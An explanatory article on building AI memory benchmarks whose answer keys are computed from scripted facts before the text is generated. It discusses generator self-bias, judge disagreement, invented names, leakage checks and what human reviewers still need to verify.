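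Excluding the generator from the ranking usually leaves out one of the strongest models, which readers want to see there. It may also not be enough, because a close relative of the generator, such as a smaller model from the same company, can repeat the same wrong keys. A builder can check for this by comparing the tested models on the items whose keys people have found to be wrong. If one model matches those keys much more often than the others do, its score on the rest of the test is probably too high as well.

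## Can the answer be fixed before the text is written?

Wrong answer keys are the main source of self-bias, and human checkers catch only some of them. One common cause of wrong keys is a generator that misreads its context, and a builder can avoid this by fixing the answers before the text is written. The builder first makes a script, a list of dated facts about an invented person or project. A program computes the reference answers from the script. A language model then writes the chats, emails or documents that contain the facts.

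For Maya, the script might record that she has coeliac disease from 12 January and that a second doctor rules it out on 20 April. If the query about food for the train is dated 1 March, the program finds that the diagnosis still applies and returns "a meal without gluten". If it is dated 1 May, the program returns "no restriction". A generator given only the January chat would return "a meal without gluten" for both dates.

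AntiLeakBench (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea earlier, using real facts. Its software searched Wikidata, a public database of structured facts, for entries that had changed after a model's training ended, such as a footballer's club. It took the question and answer from the database and used Wikipedia articles as the context. These updated facts stay new only until the next generation of models is trained on them, which is one reason later benchmark builders invented their facts.

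### From script to question

Spencer (2026), in *Ground Truth First*, used the reversed order to test how well assistants remember several weeks of chat and email. The procedure has six steps:

1. A program draws the events of a fictional user's life at random, from a fixed seed so that others can repeat the draw. Each fact has a period in which it is true, a class for how quickly such facts change, and a channel (chat, sent email or received email).
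2. For each event, the program lists the facts that the text must contain.
3. Nova Pro, an Amazon model, writes the chat or email from this list.
4. A verifier looks for every listed fact. If one is missing, Nova Pro writes the text again. If retries fail, the text stays in the benchmark with a warning.
5. A program fills in question templates from the script, without reading the texts.
6. A model receives all the finished texts and tries to answer every question. Spencer drops the questions it fails.

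Claude Haiku 4.5 answers the questions and Claude Sonnet 5 judges the answers, so Spencer chose another company's model to write the chats. Chats written by a Claude model might have been easier for Claude Haiku 4.5 to read than for another company's model.

Step 6 is necessary because a key can be true in the script even though the fact it depends on never made it into a chat, which makes the question unanswerable. Of 220 generated questions, 215 passed. In the other five, the only evidence was an email from someone else, such as a relative, and the model did not treat the claim as fact. This behavior also protects an assistant from false claims that a stranger plants in an email. Dropping the five questions makes the benchmark cleaner, but it also removes cases where a good assistant would have believed the relative.

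Without any history, the answering model still passed 15% of the questions. This is probably not leakage, because a model can pass three of the question types by saying that it doesn't know or by not repeating a planted claim. Each user has about 20 questions, and three in 20 is 15%. The rate was between 13% and 16% for every user.

Spencer hand-built the question sets for three of the 14 users in the shorter test, so the guarantee of a mechanical key does not apply to the whole benchmark.

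### A program that derives the answer

Most of Spencer's questions ask for facts that the script lists. The questions in *MemDerive* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) have answers that no single record contains. Every event in the benchmark has two forms, a sentence for the tested model to read and a formal statement for a program.

One question is how many of Vera's business trips in 2026 go outside her home country. According to the records, she works from Ashfell, Ashfell and Corby are cities in Corvia, and Lunmar and Halewick are in two other countries. She has hotel bookings for three trips, one to Lunmar and two to Halewick. In July, one of the Halewick bookings gives way to a hotel in Corby. The program then applies three rules:

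- The country of a trip is the country of the city in its current booking.
- A person's home country is the country of the city they work from.
- A trip goes outside the home country if these two countries differ.

The answer is two. A generator that had seen only the original bookings would have answered three. The record that changes the answer mentions neither Vera's home country nor the number of trips abroad.

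While it computes the answer, the program stores the derivation, including every intermediate result and the smallest set of records that supports the answer. For Vera, this set contains nine of the eleven records. A human checker can follow the derivation instead of searching the whole history.

The program also sets the key to "unknown" when the records do not settle the answer, as happens for 190 of the benchmark's 1,503 questions. For example, three of Vera's foreign trips are already visible, but the key is "unknown" until her list of trips is recorded as complete in June. A generator would probably just count the three trips.

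The program can recompute the answer key for any date, so the key also stays current as the history grows. Gao and colleagues asked a set of questions at five points in each history and analysed 106 changes in the correct answer. In 88 of them, no new record stated the new answer. A generator working from a snippet is most likely to miss these changes.

The answers are all names, sets, numbers, or yes or no, so a program can also grade them. Spencer's answers are in free text and need a judge, and the choice of judge made a large difference. When DeepSeek V3.2 regraded 8,985 of the answers, it rejected 1,029 that Claude Sonnet 5 had accepted and accepted only 54 that Sonnet had rejected. Both judges had the same keys, so a correct key does not guarantee a correct mark.

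In a gold-context trial with its reasoning mode off, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 96% of the questions in *MemDerive* correctly. The 60 or so it got wrong are a good place to start looking for faulty rules or unclear records.

### Names that no model knows

The cities of Ashfell and Corvia are invented, as are all the other people, places, products and organisations in the benchmark that a model might otherwise recognise. A model therefore needs the records that state which country each city is in. It could have skipped those records if Vera had worked from Lyon and travelled to Turin.

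*MemGym* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an early pilot of questions that require several facts from scientific documents. Without memory of the documents, models scored between 0.70 and 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. Spencer uses this result to argue for invented names, saying that leading models can answer 70% to 85% of the benchmark's questions from prior knowledge. But the judge can give partial credit, so the result is an average score, not a share of questions answered. It still shows that the pilot hardly tested memory.

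Xu and colleagues then had a language model list the people, organisations, methods, numbers and years in the material and invent a substitute for each. A program made the same substitutions in every question, answer and document. SeedRG replaces entities for the same purpose, but it uses a model to rewrite the passage, and the model can miss a name. A program with a fixed list replaces every exact match, though it can miss a nickname or an abbreviation.

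The paper describes the effect inconsistently. According to its main text, the score without memory fell to "near-zero", but an appendix puts the average at 0.113, and the final results average 0.27 over all 1,194 questions (0.33 for questions that need three steps, 0.29 for four and 0.009 for five or six). Some of that score may be partial credit. The researchers changed other parts of the procedure at the same time, and they rejected any question on which a model without memory scored above 0.5. Invented names probably account for much of the improvement, but the paper has no comparison in which only the names change.

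Invented names also don't stop a query from revealing its answer. Another part of *MemGym* tests memory of past work on software bugs. A model first extracts facts that a programmer could not find in the code, which then go into notes with distracting material. Xu and colleagues tested 7,690 questions about such facts. For 44% of them, a model could answer without the target fact, either because the question leaked the answer or because notes from an unrelated project were enough. Only 39% passed all the tests. Choosing the fact first lets the builder check the question against it, but someone still has to do the checking.

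In Maya's case, a builder could replace coeliac disease with an invented "Velsor's disease" and have the chat list the foods it rules out. No model could then rely on medical knowledge, but the item would no longer test whether an assistant knows that rye contains gluten. The change suits a builder who wants to test memory alone, but not one who also wants to test ordinary competence.

### Why correct keys do not make every item solvable

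*MEME* (2026) computes its answers from two hand-made networks of facts, one about a person's life and one about a software project. An arrow from one fact to another means that the second depends on the first. In one conversation, the user says they cycle to work because of where they live and will take the subway if they move. After the user moves, the correct answer to "How do I get to work?" is "subway". *MEME* calls this task Cascade. In the task it calls Absence, the user says only that the commute depends on where they live, so the network has no new value for the commute after the move, and the correct answer is "uncertain".

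In a gold-context trial, four models answered these shares of the questions correctly:

| Model | All six tasks | Combining facts | Cascade | Absence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 85% | 93% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87% | 95% | 60% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84% | 87% | 84% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 70% | 47% | 74% | 37% |

Most of the questions can therefore be answered, but not by every model. GPT-4.1 mini fails almost two thirds of the Absence questions even when given the facts, so its failures on the full benchmark can't all count as failures of memory. To adjust for this, the paper also divides each memory system's score by GPT-4.1 mini's score with only the facts, which raises the best system's overall result from 42% to 55%.

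Claude Sonnet 4 does better on Absence and on combining facts than Opus 4.7, which is newer and the strongest model overall. A builder who ran the gold-context trial with only one model and deleted every item it failed would therefore throw out sound items that another model can answer.

Some of the low Absence scores may also reflect items whose answers are doubtful. In a further test on 20 conversations, the researchers removed the explicit warning that a fact would change if its cause changed. Claude Sonnet 4.6's Absence score then fell from 64% to 20%, again with only the relevant facts in its context. The keyed answer was still "uncertain", because the program derives answers from the network, which still had an arrow between the two facts. But the tested model had only the text, and a reader of the text might reasonably assume that someone who cycles to work still does so after a move.

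### What can still go wrong

A program can compute correctly and still give wrong answers if its script is wrong or, as happened with MedCalc-Bench, its inputs are wrong. If the builder's rule says that people with coeliac disease must avoid wheat and barley but omits rye, every item about the disease will wrongly accept a rye sandwich. Correcting the rule fixes all of these answer keys at once, whereas a generator's errors differ from item to item.

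The structure of the script can also cause errors. Spencer found that a memory system had stored a permanent allergy as the user's current state of health, and a passing cold then replaced it. A script with only one field for health would produce the same error in the answer key. Once Maya caught a cold, the key would wrongly list bread as something she could eat.

Other scripts are consistent but unrealistic. In one conversation from *MEME*, the user has tendinitis (an inflamed tendon) and a rule that any change in this condition means giving up alcohol. The tendinitis clears up, so the answer key is "no alcohol". The question is answerable because the conversation states the rule, but few people would live by such a rule. Spencer admits that generated users are tidier than real ones. The six users with the longest histories also come from only two of the three character types, and users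 of the same type share the outline of their working lives, so the 108 questions about them cover fewer than 108 independent cases.

The text can also contradict the script. In the sample conversation in *MEME*, the script lists *The Quorath Codex* as a book, but the user says "I've been watching a show called The Quorath Codex." GPT-4o wrote the conversations and marked where each fact appeared, and Gemini 2.5 Flash then audited them. Gemini's instructions allowed close paraphrases, and a check for the title alone would miss the error.

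Additions are harder to catch than omissions, because a verifier with a list of required facts checks only for those facts. The first release of *MEME* had ten Absence questions whose answer key was "uncertain" even though the conversation stated the new value. The researchers now exclude these questions, which leaves 684, but earlier versions of their results included them. Spencer's verifier has the same gap. The answerability test exposed one case of invented content, but it can miss others, because a model can answer a question correctly from a text that also contains false additions. A fuller check would have a second model list everything the text states about the user and compare the list with the script in both directions. Spencer leaves this for future work.

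The method also works only for questions whose answers a program can compute. Gao and colleagues exclude subjective preferences and open-ended planning. No program can derive the best lunch for Maya's journey, or a tactful way to tell her colleagues that she can't eat their cake. If builders keep only computable questions, they get reliable answer keys, but the test becomes narrower, with more counting and looking up and less of the judgement that people want from an assistant.

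### What people still have to check

For Maya's item, a builder can compromise by having the program compute a constraint instead of a meal. The answer key becomes "nothing that contains wheat, barley or rye", and a judge model decides whether the proposed lunch complies. People then have less to check, and they can do some of the checking before the text is written.

Reviewers should start with the rules. A dietitian can confirm once which grains a person with coeliac disease must avoid, and the answer holds for every item that uses the rule. The two networks in *MEME* have a total of 61 arrows, which a careful reviewer could check in a day, while the 684 questions would take much longer. The reviewer should also check whether the events make sense together, for example whether a second doctor would rule out the disease based on one conversation.

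Next, someone has to read a sample of the finished chats for details that are not in the script. The writing model might have Maya mention the croissant she had for breakfast. A verifier that looks for her diagnosis will approve the chat, but the croissant gives the tested model a reason to doubt that she still avoids gluten. If the writing model adds that she always takes rice salad on trains, the chat leaks the answer, because the tested model can copy the lunch without connecting it to her illness.

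The query still needs a closed-book trial, because a template can leak information as easily as a generator can. "What can I eat on the train, given my condition?" reveals that Maya has a condition, and if a builder uses this template for every illness, every item will reveal that the person asking has one.

Finally, people have to compare the key with what a sensible assistant would do. The script has no restriction after 20 April, so the program accepts a cheese sandwich. But if Maya wrote only that the second doctor "doesn't think it's coeliac", an assistant that asks whether she is eating bread again arguably gives the better reply. The judge would need instructions to accept that reply, and probably only a person who reads the message would notice that it doesn't clearly end the restriction, as the script does.
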